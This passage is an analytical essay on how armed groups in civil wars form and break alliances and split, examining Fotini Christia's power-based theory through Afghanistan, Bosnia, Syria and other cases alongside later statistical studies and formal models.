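In a hypothetical example, three groups have 100 points of power between them, any alliance with more than 50 points wins, and the winners divide the gains in proportion to their strength. At first A has 40 points, B has 35 and C has 25. Then B wins some battles against A, leaving B with 45 and A with 30.

| Alliance | Division of the gains before the battles | Division of the gains after the battles |
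|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 53%, B 47% | A 40%, B 60% |
| A and C | A 62%, C 38% | A 55%, C 45% |
| B and C | B 58%, C 42% | B 64%, C 36% |

Before the battles, B and C each do best with the other, so they ally against A. Afterwards, C would get 36% by staying with B but 45% by joining A, and A also does best with C. C therefore changes sides, although it has lost nothing and its ally has been winning. B could offer C half the gains to stay, but C has no reason to believe that B would keep this promise after the war.

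C always gains more by allying with the weaker of its two possible partners, as long as the pair can still win. Suppose A has a strength of 40 and B has 35. If B takes just three points from A, B becomes the stronger of the two and loses C as an ally. A single battle can therefore overturn an alliance when groups are this close in strength.

Shared religion, language or ideology plays little part in how leaders choose allies. Christia argues that they choose for reasons of power and then look for something they have in common with the new ally but not with the new enemy. Two groups may present themselves as fellow defenders of Islam, and a year later one may accuse the other of having always oppressed it. Leaders tell these stories because their followers care about them. Christia accepts that shared identity and trust are much stronger within a group, though heavy losses can still split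 it.

Her main evidence that identity doesn't determine alliances is how often they change. Religion and language stay much the same over a few years of war, so alliances determined by them should be stable too. This rules out identity as the only cause, but identity could still limit which alliances are possible while power determines when groups move between them.

### Afghanistan, 1992 to 1998

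The Afghan war of 1992 to 1998 began when the communist government collapsed and the mujahedin, the Islamic rebels who had fought it and its Soviet allies, turned on each other. Four leaders mattered most at the start.

| Leader | Group | Main following |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Shah Massoud | Jamiat-i Islami | Tajiks |
| Abdul Rashid Dostum | Junbish | Uzbeks |
| Gulbuddin Hekmatyar | Hizb-i Islami | Pashtuns |
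| Abdul Ali Mazari | Hizb-i Wahdat | Hazaras |

For her chapter *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, Christia needed to measure each group's power over time, but nobody had kept reliable records. She digitised declassified Soviet maps and used them to trace the territory each group held, province by province. Her sources also included interviews with warlords, religious rulings, American diplomatic cables and the testimony of Afghans held at Guantanamo Bay.

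Dostum had been on the communist side. Early in 1992 the Uzbek and Turkmen militias of the north mutinied against President Najibullah and, according to Human Rights Watch, became the core of Junbish. The government fell in April, and Massoud, Dostum and Mazari then kept Hekmatyar from taking Kabul. Other groups had good reason to fear him, since his party had a highly centralised command and, according to UCDP's *Hizb-i Islami-yi Afghanistan*, regularly disarmed neighbouring groups.

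Massoud now held the ministries and much of the capital, and his partners began to leave him. By early 1993 Mazari had joined Hekmatyar, whom he had fought the year before. Hazaras are mostly Shia and had long suffered under Pashtun rule, so a Sunni Pashtun party was an unlikely ally for them. In January 1994 Dostum also went over to Hekmatyar, and the three attacked Kabul together, but Massoud held on. Christia's theory predicts both moves, since each partner left the group that had gained most from their earlier victory.

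In November 1994 the Taliban, a new group of religious students with support from Pakistan, captured the southern city of Kandahar. By February 1995 they were close to Kabul and had driven Hekmatyar from his bases south of the city. Massoud attacked Mazari's forces in March, trapping them between his own troops and the Taliban. Mazari made a deal with the Taliban, who disarmed some of his men, then seized and killed him. The Taliban were much stronger than Mazari's group, and nobody could enforce the agreement.

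In June 1996 Hekmatyar became prime minister in the government he had been shelling for years, but the Taliban still took Kabul in September. Within weeks Massoud, Dostum and Mazari's successor had formed what became known as the Northern Alliance. The alliance was loose, and UCDP's *Hizb-i Wahdat* covers fighting between two of its members, Wahdat and Junbish.

The quickest reversal came in May 1997. Abdul Malik Pahlawan, one of Dostum's commanders, agreed to share power with the Taliban and let them into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he changed his mind because, according to *How civil wars evolve* (MIT News, 2012), he had realised that his group would have less power than he had hoped. His fighters and two other ethnic groups drove the Taliban out in a bloody battle. The Taliban captured the city in August 1998, and by the autumn they controlled almost 90% of Afghanistan.

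The end of the war is harder to explain with Christia's theory than the beginning. The theory predicts that weaker groups will combine against the strongest, so they should have held together against the Taliban from 1996 onwards. Some did, but many commanders joined the Taliban instead. The theory allows for this, because when a group is about to win outright, joining it may be the only way to survive. But unless Christia can specify in advance how close to victory a group must be before others join it, the theory fits both commanders who resisted the Taliban and commanders who joined them.

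Christia attributes the Taliban's rise largely to Pakistani support. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Staniland objects that Pakistan had earlier backed Hekmatyar without getting the same result. He thinks the Taliban's internal organisation made the difference, because they stayed together despite serious setbacks in the mid-1990s. They did quarrel among themselves, and Christia's book opens with a decree in which their leader, Mullah Omar, begs his officials to stop accusing each other behind their backs. But they remained one group while their opponents kept changing allies, and Christia herself thinks these changes prevented any of the other groups from gaining the upper hand.

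### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

Bosnia is a simpler case because it had three main parties, the Muslims (Bosniaks), Serbs and Croats, and one obvious division between them, religion. Christia chose it partly for this reason in *The Bosnian Civil War, 1992–1995*. If identity determines alliances anywhere, it should do so there, and the Catholic Croats and Orthodox Serbs should have allied against the Muslims. She spent nine months collecting evidence, including interviews with local commanders and convicted war criminals. She measured each side's power by its pre-war population and military equipment and the territory it held during the war.

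These measures don't all rank the parties in the same order. In the 1991 census, Muslims were about 44% of the population, Serbs 31% and Croats 17%. But the Bosnian Serbs inherited most of the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons in Bosnia, and within months after war broke out in April 1992 they held about 70% of the country. The Muslims and Croats allied against them. Christia's theory predicts this alliance, which crossed the religious line.

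In 1993 the Muslims and Croats went to war with each other in central Bosnia and in Herzegovina, in the south. Pischedda, another contributor to the roundtable, calls this an anomaly. By then the Serbs were even stronger than at the start, so their two opponents had more reason to stay together.

Christia argues that regional balances of power had become more important than the national one. The Serbs dominated Bosnia as a whole, but the balance was different in eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia, and Herzegovina. Local alliances also differed, in ways that neither a common religion nor a settled national alliance can explain. Serb forces helped the Croats against the Muslims around the central town of Žepče, but helped the Muslims against the Croats in parts of Herzegovina.

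Pischedda accepts that the regional patterns look like balancing, but points out that Christia does not explain when groups start to follow the regional balance instead of the national one. This is a serious gap, because a researcher who can choose the level after seeing the result will usually find one that fits. Christia replies that regional leaders become more important when their side is weak, and agrees that the question needs more research. Croats and Muslims also had a simpler incentive to fight. In January 1993, international mediators proposed dividing Bosnia into provinces, most of which would be dominated by one of the three peoples, so both sides had reason to seize mixed areas before any settlement.

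Muslims also fought each other. In the north-west, the businessman and politician Fikret Abdić broke with the government in Sarajevo in September 1993 and set up his own territory with Serb help. His forces fought the mainly Muslim Bosnian army until 1995.

In March 1994 the Muslims and Croats made peace and agreed to form a federation. Pischedda attributes this to intense American pressure, since the Serbs had been the strongest party all along and the balance of power had not changed enough to explain it. Christia's theory allows for outside intervention, but then the intervention rather than the theory explains the alliance. In 1995 the restored allies and the Croatian army pushed the Serbs back to about half of the country while NATO aircraft bombed Serb positions, and the war ended that autumn.

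Christia's theory therefore explains the 1992 alliance well, but it needs an extra assumption to explain the 1993 war between the allies, and it barely explains their reconciliation.

### Other wars and the importance of a balanced contest

Christia developed the theory from these two wars, so they cannot also serve as independent tests of it. She then examined earlier wars in the same two countries. The Afghan war of 1978 to 1989 was mainly between communists and mujahedin, and the rebel parties were much more ethnically mixed than in the later war. Christia finds that alliances followed the balance of power there too. But in *The Afghan Communist-Mujahedin War, 1978–1989* (2012), she notes that some readers may consider this an easy test, since people can give up an ideology more easily than an ethnicity.

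Her chapter *The Bosnian Civil War, 1941–1945* (2012) uses wartime archives from all sides. The main local forces were the communist Partisans, the Serb royalist Chetniks and the fascist Croat Ustashe, while Germany and Italy occupied the country. The Chetnik leader Dobroslav Jevđević observed that the masses "are fluid and are joining the stronger party". He was describing ordinary people, who could not expect a share of power whichever side they chose and so had little reason to prefer the weaker one. This may be why popular support can shift towards a likely winner while armed groups combine against it.

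Christia also compiled data on 53 multiparty civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Groups changed alliances at least once in 45 of these wars and three or more times in 27. The average was about 0.33 shifts a year, or one every three years. It falls to 0.25 when wars are weighted by length, because groups in longer wars changed sides less often per year. Mampilly, the third reviewer in the roundtable, was surprised that Christia left out the war in southern Sudan, which had a great many splits and changes of alliance.

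During the war in Afghanistan, which lasted a little over six years, leaders made or changed alliances about seven times, from Mazari's move to Hekmatyar by early 1993 to Malik's break with the Taliban in May 1997. That is more than three times the average rate, though Christia may count shifts differently.

She expects switching to be common where the parties are roughly equal and rarer where a strong government dominates. Her examples are Lebanon, where the government was weak, and Guatemala, where it was strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government has 70 points of power and three rebel groups have 12, 10 and 8. Even together the rebels have only 30, so no alliance between them can win. If the smallest group takes three points from the largest, the rebels' ranking changes, but they still cannot win, so nobody has a new reason to switch. The government would have to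 lose about 20 points before alliances could decide the war.

Afghanistan and Bosnia, the wars that inspired Fotini Christia's theory of wartime alliances, are weak evidence about what divided rebels do when they face a cohesive state. In Afghanistan after 1992, the state was mainly a prize, and whoever held Kabul was one armed group among several. In Bosnia, the internationally recognised government was one of three parties, and not the strongest. Christia's comparison of 53 wars is more relevant. In those wars, alliances were less likely to change where the government had most of the power, as the theory predicts.

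But a low rate of switching doesn't mean that the rebels are cooperating. Groups that never ally have no alliance to leave, and they may try to destroy each other, as the cases of the Tamil Tigers and the Algerian FLN show. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Pischedda and Staniland both question whether the concept of a minimum winning coalition applies to wars like these. Most rebels start as small bands that could not win an open battle even if they all joined together. They hope to grow, or to outlast a government that cares less about the outcome. A group with 10% of the power may win such a war if the other side gives up, so victory doesn't require a coalition with more than half. Christia replies that her theory is about probabilities, so individual exceptions do not refute it, and that it correctly predicts less switching in these wars. But the theory doesn't explain which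 weak rebels ally and which fight each other.

### The cost of a longer war

Pischedda also objects that Christia pays too little attention to the disadvantages of a longer war. An alliance only just strong enough to win will probably take longer to do so, which leaves more time for setbacks, such as a foreign sponsor withdrawing its support or a partner splitting. A large alliance can survive such a setback, but a minimum winning coalition may lose the war because of it. A group that cares about its chances of winning, and not only about its share, may therefore prefer to stay in an alliance larger than necessary.

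The invented example depends heavily on this point. It assumed that any alliance with more than 50 points was certain to win. Suppose instead that an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of the power. In the original situation, with A at 40 points, B at 35 and C at 25, C's prospects would be:

- With A: a 65% chance of winning, and 25/65 of the gains, so 25% on average.
- With B: a 60% chance of winning, and 25/60 of the gains, so again 25%.

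C no longer has a reason to prefer the weaker partner. If extra strength improves the chance of winning more than proportionally, or if C wants the war to end soon, it should choose A, the stronger partner. Christia's prediction holds when additional partners add little to the chance of victory, which is most likely when an alliance is already well ahead.

Christia replies that she does take the damage of a longer war into account, but that winning as the weaker partner can be worse. In her theory, a group wins only if it survives as an independent organisation, so prolonging the war can be safer than a victory after which the stronger partner may destroy it. Mazari's death shows that this fear was realistic. But a group may also be destroyed because it left an alliance, and Staniland complains that the theory treats changing sides as easy. Allies may attack a group that they suspect is about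 to defect, so some groups stay because leaving is too dangerous.

### Alliances that never form and followers who refuse

Some groups refuse to ally even when it would help them. Staniland's examples are the Yugoslav communists, who never joined the Ustashe, and Massoud, who kept resisting the Taliban while others fled or joined them. A theory based only on power cannot easily explain why some leaders in a weak position make deals and others do not. Staniland also points out that alliances vary in depth. Serb help for Muslims against Croats in parts of Bosnia was temporary and opportunistic, and it did not change either side's aims.

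Christia responds that groups in a collapsing state care mainly about survival, so other political aims matter less. This may be true of Kabul in 1993, but it is less convincing for insurgencies such as those in Myanmar or north-east India, where the state has not collapsed and groups have lasted for decades.

Staniland also finds it odd that, in Christia's theory, identity holds people together within a group but barely matters between groups. A group is itself a kind of alliance of local commanders and their followers. If those commanders want power as much as their leaders do, it is not obvious why they stay. Christia answers that every theory has to take something as given, and that hers does not try to explain how groups form.

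In Christia's account, leaders can justify almost any alliance to their followers. Mampilly objects that many of Riek Machar's and Colonel Karuna's fighters rejected their leaders' justifications and deserted, even when they understood the tactical reasons for changing sides. Christia agrees that the limits of such justifications deserve more research, but says that desertions do not disprove her account of when leaders change sides.

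Desertion also affects the calculation that leaders are supposed to make. Suppose that, after the battles in the invented example, C loses 10 of its 25 points when it joins A. A and C would then have 45 points together, the same as B, and C's remaining 15 points would be only a third of the alliance's strength instead of 45%. A leader who expects this may decide not to switch.

Mampilly and Staniland also think that Christia is attacking a position that hardly anyone holds, since most scholars already accept that wartime alliances follow interests. Christia names several scholars who treat ethnic identities as fixed in wartime, including Barry Posen and Chaim Kaufmann. Their work is mostly about why ethnic groups stick together and find it hard to make peace with each other, which is not quite a theory of how armed groups choose allies. Christia has good evidence against the claim that identity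 alone determines alliances, but this does not show that identity has no influence. Later researchers have tested separately whether it does.

### Later studies of who allies with whom

It is not clear how common rebel alliances are. *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, by Popovic, cites Seden Akcinaroglu's finding that government opponents cooperated in fewer than half of all civil conflicts since the Second World War. But Walter found that about half of civil wars had only one rebel group. If Akcinaroglu's figure includes those wars, rebels may have cooperated in most of the wars that had more than one group.

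In 2019 Emily Kalah Gade and co-authors studied alliances in Syria, where hundreds of armed groups were active, and found that groups with similar ideologies were more likely to ally. In 2021 Christopher Blair and co-authors found that militant organisations in general were more likely to keep cooperating under government repression if they shared an ideology.

Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, extended the study of alliances to every pair of rebel groups that fought the same government at the same time between 1946 and 2015. Pairs were more likely to ally if both groups claimed to fight for the same people, whether an ethnic group or a section of society that their ideology describes as exploited, such as peasants or workers. A shared ideological constituency had a larger effect than a shared ethnic one, and its effect was more consistent across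 statistical methods.

Balcells and colleagues explain the difference by the drawbacks and risks of an alliance. Negotiating takes effort, partners lose some freedom to act, and supporters may object. In the Philippines, for example, the Moro National Liberation Front at first avoided working with communist rebels because it did not want to alienate its Muslim supporters and foreign sponsors. Groups that share an ethnicity or an ideology have fewer of these problems because their aims are compatible. But groups of the same ethnicity also fear being taken over by each other, as Pischedda had argued in his work on infighting. Groups that share only an ideology have less reason to fear this.

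The types of alliance fit this explanation. Groups with a shared ideological constituency tended to make formal alliances, while groups that shared only an ethnicity usually cooperated informally and could quickly leave if their partner became a threat.

These results weaken Christia's claim that shared identity is mostly a justification leaders give after choosing their allies, but they do not refute her explanation of when alliances change. Ideology changes too slowly to explain why Dostum fought for Massoud in 1993 and against him in 1994. The two studies also cover different kinds of alliances. Balcells and colleagues look only at alliances between rebels fighting the same government, whereas many of the changes in Afghanistan and Bosnia were between groups fighting over who would be the government.

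Foreign sponsors can also make alliances easier. Navin Bapat and Kanisha Bond argued in 2012 that an outside state which supports several groups can reduce the commitment problem between them, because it can punish a partner that breaks its promises. Weak groups can join an alliance with less fear as a result. The United States played a similar role in Bosnia in 1994, though it was pressing two parties to stop fighting each other as well as to coordinate against a third.

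### Cooperation without an agreement

Many rebel groups cooperate without a formal agreement, by attacking the same enemy at the same time, opening a second front or leaving each other alone. Steinwand and Metternich (2022), in *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, call these arrangements tacit coalitions. They found that groups were more likely to form one if they were about equally strong, if their joint strength was not too great, and if they fought better together than separately. The first two results support Christia. Equal partners have less to fear from each other, and groups seem to avoid alliances much larger than necessary. But ethnic ties and geography also helped groups fight well together, so identity mattered here for practical military reasons.

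A 2017 working paper models alliances that improve the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Each side's strength is its combined forces raised to a power, α, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A side with 60% of the combatants' total forces has a 60% chance of winning when α is 1 and about a 65% chance when α is 1.5, because an α above 1 makes larger alliances disproportionately effective. The winners then either divide the gains equally or fight over them, in which case each can expect a share in proportion to its strength.

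In Steinwand and Metternich's model, each party names the alliance it wants, and an alliance forms only if all its members name the same one. An outcome is stable if no party could do better by changing only its own choice. With four equally strong parties, one of them the government, all 15 possible groupings are stable. Fewer groupings are stable when the parties are unequal in strength. If the government has 40% of the power and one rebel group has 36%, for instance, the two might join forces against the smaller groups.

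In the model, a government with more than half of the power always fought alone, because a rebel ally would add too little to its chance of winning to be worth a share of the gains. Real governments in this position do take in rebels, as Sri Lanka's did with Karuna, who had inside knowledge to offer and needed protection. The model's measure of strength doesn't capture this kind of exchange well.

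In the model, three rebel groups facing a dominant government have five stable outcomes: all three unite, any two ally without the third, or each fights alone. Fighting alone is stable even though the rebels would do better together, because a group gains nothing by proposing an alliance unless the others propose the same one. In Syria, the main secular and Islamist rebels coordinated in December 2012, partly under pressure from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A year later, while Assad was still in power, the strongest Islamist groups formed their own front and stopped working with the secular command.

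## What splits rebel movements and what unites them

Like alliances, groups can split, and the parts usually compete with each other afterward. But most new groups do not come from splits. In *Fueling Factionalism?* (2020), Duursma and Fliervoet cite a count of 149 groups that entered ongoing civil wars between 1975 and 2013. Of these, 59 had broken away from another group and 90 had no known ties to an existing group.

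### Defeats that hit one region hardest

Christia extends her theory of alliances to explain why groups split. In her account, a group consists of subgroups that existed before the war, usually in different regions, and each has its own local leaders. Some of these leaders were already rivals, but mutual trust and the threat of punishment discourage them from leaving. Victories also help hold the group together by convincing the leaders that they are on the winning side. Defeats usually hurt some subgroups far more than others, and the group then tends to break along the old regional or personal lines.

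Suppose a group has 3,000 fighters, 1,000 from each of three regions, and loses 600 of them in a campaign. If each region loses 200, the balance of power among the three regional commanders stays the same. If one region loses all 600, its commander has 400 fighters left, and the region's share of the group falls from a third to a sixth. That commander may suspect that the leadership sacrificed the region, and can expect little power after a victory. The commander could fight on alone, join an enemy of the group, or try to take the group over.

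Across Christia's 53 wars, an average of 46% of the original warring parties had at least one split or takeover, and only six wars had none. These figures don't show that uneven losses caused the breaks. Michael Woldemariam's research on the Horn of Africa complicates that explanation. He found that groups split after gaining territory as well as after losing it, and held together best during a stalemate. Perhaps a group that is winning has more to quarrel over, and its factions need each other less.

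### Mass violence against a group's supporters

Schubiger, in *One for All?* (2023), argues that a rebel group is more likely to split when the government massacres the civilians who support it, because the violence strengthens fighters' loyalty to the comrades around them while weakening their loyalty to the organisation.

State attacks drive civilians to join the rebels. These recruits want revenge or protection, and they may be very determined to fight the state without caring much about the group's programme. The group needs to screen and train them more carefully than usual, but it has less time to do so because it is also moving, hiding and looking for new sources of food and information. In El Salvador, rebels responded to bombing and other attacks by splitting battalion-sized forces into small units, sometimes of five people or fewer.

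A rebel group can split when fighters within a unit depend on each other to survive while senior commanders lose contact and start to disagree about what to do. A mid-level commander who wants to leave can then count on loyal subordinates and plenty of recruits. If loyalty were weak at every level, fighters would desert one by one and the group would shrink without splitting.

The IRA's split in 1969 and 1970 partly followed this pattern. Its members disagreed about how to respond to attacks on Catholics in Northern Ireland, and about half joined the new Provisional IRA, which also attracted most of the new recruits. But groups can adapt. The Provisionals later cut their membership and recruited more carefully, and the Tamil Tigers tightened their screening after anti-Tamil violence in July 1983 brought a surge of applicants.

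Schubiger tested the theory on 382 groups that fought their own governments between 1946 and 2008. For each one, she recorded whether the government had targeted the group's suspected civilian supporters during a campaign that killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. This had happened to about half the groups, and 22% of those later split, compared with 5% of the rest. She counted a split only if the new group later took part in violence that killed at least 25 people in a year, so the data leave out smaller splinters.

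She then weighted the groups to make the two halves similar in other respects, such as foreign support, control of territory and earlier splits. In these models, mass violence raised the chance of a split by 23 percentage points.

The true effect may be smaller, because Schubiger starts counting splits at different times for different groups. If a group's supporters suffered mass violence, she counts from the start of the violence, which may be the first year of the war. For other groups, she leaves out the first five years. She may therefore count a split in a group's third year if its supporters suffered mass violence, but not otherwise. The effect remains when she shortens the five years to two. When she excludes no years, it is still positive but no longer statistically significant in the weighted models.

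Schubiger also followed groups year by year until their first split. Mass violence was associated with about four times the risk of a split when she controlled for other factors, and about one and a half times when she did not, but both estimates were imprecise. A stricter comparison over short periods found no significant effect. The cause is also hard to identify because, of the 43 affected groups that split, 18 did so more than five years after the violence began.

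Schubiger does not claim to have proved that the violence caused the splits. Her results give good reason to doubt that massacres generally hold rebel groups together, but they do not reliably show how often massacres split them.

### Peace talks

While a group is only fighting, its leaders can avoid deciding exactly what they want. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, preferred to postpone debates about ideology until it had won. Negotiations force leaders to state their terms, and some members will find those terms unacceptable. In the southern Philippines, a faction left the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in 2011 because the Front's leaders were negotiating for autonomy instead of independence.

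Members may also disagree about who should represent them in talks, or suspect that the negotiators will keep the best posts for themselves. Talks often bring a pause in the fighting, which makes it safer to leave the movement. A leader might arrange a split, since two delegations may get more seats than one.

Duursma and Fliervoet studied conflicts between 1975 and 2011, with one entry for each group in each year that it fought a government. For an otherwise typical group, the yearly chance of a split was 0.5% without peace talks and 3.3% with them. They then separated the stages of the talks:

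| Stage of the peace process | Yearly chance of a split |
|---|---|
| No peace process | 0.7% |
| Talks continue without an agreement that year | 11.6% |
| Parties conclude an agreement | 2.9% |

Splits were not significantly more common while the parties were carrying out an agreement.

Some earlier researchers dated each split by the new group's first appearance in the UCDP data, which requires 25 deaths. Duursma and Fliervoet instead used the year the group broke away. Only 14 of 53 splinter groups entered the data in that same year, and the average delay was 3.4 years, so a researcher using the date of first appearance could easily miss the talks that came just before a split.

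However, the estimates rest on only 29 splits in years of active fighting. In the main model, the odds of a split were about six times as high with talks as without them, but they were only about three times as high when Duursma and Fliervoet compared years with talks to similar years without. (The percentages in the paper's conclusion do not match its results, but the yearly chances above are consistent with the main model.) The 11.6% figure is also open to another interpretation, since a split during negotiations may have prevented the group from signing an agreement that year.

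### Repression and concessions

Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham (2016), in *E pluribus unum, ex uno plures*, used a new dataset and a case study of Punjab in India to examine why whole self-determination movements become divided. They found some support for several theories, but competition was central, both between the movement and the state and among the movement's factions. State repression, state concessions, the turn to violence and changes in the movement's demands all contributed to division.

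Repression and concessions both give factions something new to disagree about. Factions have to decide whether to fight back after a crackdown, or whether to accept a concession and who should benefit from it. The evidence on concessions is more consistent than the evidence on repression. In a 2018 study, Fjelde and Nilsson found that concessions made new rebel groups more likely to form, but they found no such effect for repression.

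### When a ruler divides people on purpose

Some governments divide their opponents deliberately. They invite some commanders to talks and exclude others, kill leaders, or support one organisation against another, as South Africa's security services supported the Inkatha Freedom Party against the ANC. The effectiveness of these tactics is hard to measure, because governments hide them and may be most likely to try them on movements that are already divided.

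Economists and political scientists have used formal models to work out when a ruler would gain from division. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier consider a corrupt ruler whom citizens could remove if they cooperated. The ruler threatens to impose punitive taxes on anyone who proposes his removal and to give the money to those whose support the proposer needs. If everyone believes the threat, nobody proposes it, and the ruler never has to pay.

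Kenkel (2023), in *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*, asks whether a ruler who lives off a population would want it to be divided in the first place. In his model, the ruler sets a tax rate, and several equally large factions then divide their labour between three activities:

- producing goods, which the ruler taxes;
- resisting the ruler, which lowers the tax that everyone actually pays;
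- fighting the other factions for a larger share of whatever the ruler leaves.

A faction shares the benefits of resisting the ruler with every other faction, but it alone benefits when it fights them. As the number of factions rises, each one gets a smaller share of the benefits of resistance, so they resist less and fight each other more. The ruler can then raise the tax rate, but there is less to tax because people who are fighting are not producing anything.

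The online appendix to *Social Conflict and the Predatory State* contains a version of the model with simple formulas. The population has one unit of labour in total, which could produce one unit of goods if everyone worked or prevent all taxation if everyone resisted. With N factions, output is 1/N and the ruler's best tax rate is N/(N + 1), the highest rate that provokes no resistance. Revenue is output times the tax rate, or 1/(N + 1).

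Now suppose the ruler's revenue comes from an oil field worth one unit, which produces the same income whether or not people work. The factions choose only between resisting the ruler and fighting each other, and the ruler's revenue is (N − 1)/N.

| Factions | Output from labour | Tax rate on labour | Revenue from labour | Revenue from oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
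| 5 | 0.20 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.80 |

A ruler who depends on labour takes a larger share from five factions than from one, but earns only a third as much. A ruler who depends on oil gains from every additional faction. A united population keeps all the oil only because in this version full resistance prevents all taxation. If the ruler has both kinds of income, revenue first falls as the number of factions rises and then increases. The more valuable the oil, the fewer factions it takes for revenue to start increasing.

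A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva about an earlier version of the model describes divide and conquer as a second-best strategy. A ruler would profit more from a united population, but if the population is already divided, the ruler may gain by turning the factions against each other. In the published model, a ruler who depends on labour gains nothing by favouring one of two factions with lower taxes, because the more heavily taxed faction works less and takes more from the other.

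These results concern a ruler who is already in control, whereas a government fighting a rebellion first has to win. The appendix models a closer case, in which an outsider of fixed strength tries to conquer a divided population. Each faction splits its labour between keeping the outsider out and improving its own chance of ruling afterwards. The more factions there are, the less likely each one is to rule, so they put less effort into the common defence and the outsider is more likely to win. Division can therefore help an outsider conquer a territory, though the territory is then worth less to tax.

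The model leaves out much of what happens in real civil wars. Its factions are all the same size, have no foreign sponsors and cannot make separate deals with the ruler. It also treats the number of factions as fixed, so it does not account for what a government would have to spend or give up to create new ones.

### Unity by force and unity by institutions

One group can unite a rebel movement by destroying its rivals. The Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) began an armed struggle for independence from Ethiopia in 1961. In the 1970s, a series of defections left several organisations of similar strength with no institutions to connect them. Two of the factions joined to form the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF). The ELF and the breakaway factions fought each other from 1972 to 1974, then attacked the city of Asmara together in early 1975.

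The truce did not last. In 1978 Ethiopia, with Soviet weapons, retook most of the territory the two fronts had captured. The fronts went to war with each other again in 1980. By 1981 the EPLF had driven the ELF out of Eritrea, with help from rebels in the neighbouring Ethiopian region of Tigray, and it absorbed much of what was left of its rival. Bakke and colleagues use Eritrea as an example of a movement that went from extreme fragmentation to a degree of cohesion that few others reach.

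The EPLF captured Asmara in 1991, and Eritrea became independent in 1993. The EPLF's dominance probably helped, because it could use all its resources against Ethiopia instead of guarding against a rival front. But the Tamil Tigers also eliminated their rivals and lost, and the EPLF needed another ten years to win. By then the Soviet Union had stopped supporting the Ethiopian government, and the Tigrayan rebels were advancing on the Ethiopian capital.

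The Armenian militias in Nagorno-Karabakh became one army without one of them first destroying the others, partly because the State Defense Committee could build on the region's bureaucracy. Conventional warfare also encouraged them to unite, because fighting with tanks and artillery along a continuous front requires a central command, while guerrillas can fight in separate bands on separate fronts.

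The Armenians also had an urgent reason to unite, because an Azerbaijani offensive in the summer of 1992 had taken a large part of the region. Azerbaijan faced a similar threat in 1993, but its armed groups did not unite. While the country was losing territory, Surat Huseynov, a wealthy businessman who had financed and led his own troops, marched on Baku and brought down the president. Azerbaijan had its own state and more people than Armenia and Karabakh combined, but it had no institution that its armed groups had to obey. The comparison suggests that military danger helps to unite a movement when there is already an institution for its groups to join.

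### Pressure from outside sponsors

Sponsors can help hold a movement together. States that host a rebel government-in-exile sometimes use their intelligence services to prevent defections and splits. The Organisation of African Unity's Liberation Committee pressed movements fighting colonial rule and apartheid to form common institutions. Other sponsors prefer to keep their clients divided, because a weak, dependent group is easier to control.

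The effect also depends on who receives the support. Henning Tamm, whose work Duursma and Fliervoet summarise, argues that a rebel leader who controls the money and weapons can keep rivals in line. If sponsors also support an internal rival, the rival may become strong enough to defy the leader but not to overthrow him, and the group is then likely to split. This happened to the Congolese rebel group RCD in 1999. Its sponsors, Rwanda and Uganda, fell out, and it split into a faction backed by Rwanda and another backed by Uganda. A single sponsor, or several that agree, may therefore unite a group that competing sponsors would divide. In Schubiger's data, groups with foreign support were not significantly more or less likely to split.

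### A shared threat of death in the Warsaw Ghetto

The Jews whom the Germans confined in the Warsaw Ghetto had belonged to many political parties before the war, from the nationalist right to the socialist and communist left, and their underground organisations kept these divisions. Between July and September 1942 the Germans deported about 265,000 people from the ghetto, nearly all of them to the Treblinka death camp. At first the Germans exempted people with certain jobs, and some community leaders opposed armed resistance because they hoped most of the ghetto would survive.

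The left-wing and centrist organisations united in the Jewish Combat Organization only during and after these deportations. The right had its own force, the Jewish Military Union. The two forces never merged, but they coordinated their plans, and both fought in the uprising that began on 19 April 1943. Bakke and colleagues quote the judgement that "certainty of common death" made this cooperation possible.

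The ghetto therefore supports the idea that an extreme threat can overcome deep political differences. But by the autumn of 1942 perhaps 55,000 to 60,000 people were left there, and the few hundred fighters had hardly any weapons. Even united, they had no realistic chance of defeating the German army. They fought mainly because they no longer expected to survive, so the organisations had little private advantage left to compete over.

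### Syria and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the strongest group in Syria's Idlib province, combined force with institutions. Led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, the Islamist group was formally created by a merger of several groups in January 2017, but it grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which had broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. In July 2017 HTS attacked its strongest rival, Ahrar al-Sham, and defeated it within days, gaining control of the main border crossing with Turkey and its customs income. Russia, Turkey and Iran had recently negotiated a truce for the area, so HTS could turn on its rivals with less risk that the Syrian army would take advantage. This looks like another window of opportunity of the kind Pischedda describes.

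HTS set up a civil administration later in 2017. In January 2019 it defeated another rival, Nour al-Din al-Zenki, and the remaining groups accepted its administration across most of rebel-held Idlib. It also suppressed jihadists who had stayed loyal to al-Qaeda. Several Turkish-backed groups survived but coordinated their military operations with HTS through a joint command.

On 27 November 2024 HTS and its allies attacked government forces west of Aleppo. They took the city within days, and Assad fled from Damascus on 8 December. HTS's dominance in Idlib almost certainly helped, because the group could tax the region, train its troops in peace and plan the operation without rivals fighting behind its lines.

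But dominance alone cannot explain the victory, because HTS was already dominant in 2019. From that spring until March 2020, the Syrian army and the Russian air force retook a large part of the Idlib region, and the offensive stopped only after Turkey intervened. By late 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. Many Syrian soldiers were poorly paid and unwilling to fight. HTS had used the years since the 2020 ceasefire to professionalise its forces and build drones.

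HTS did not unite the whole Syrian opposition before winning. Turkish-backed groups in the north fought their own campaign, partly against Kurdish-led forces, and rebels from the south entered Damascus before HTS did. HTS's dominance in one province gave the opposition a cohesive force that could start the offensive, and other groups joined once the army began to collapse.

### When a common threat unites and when it divides

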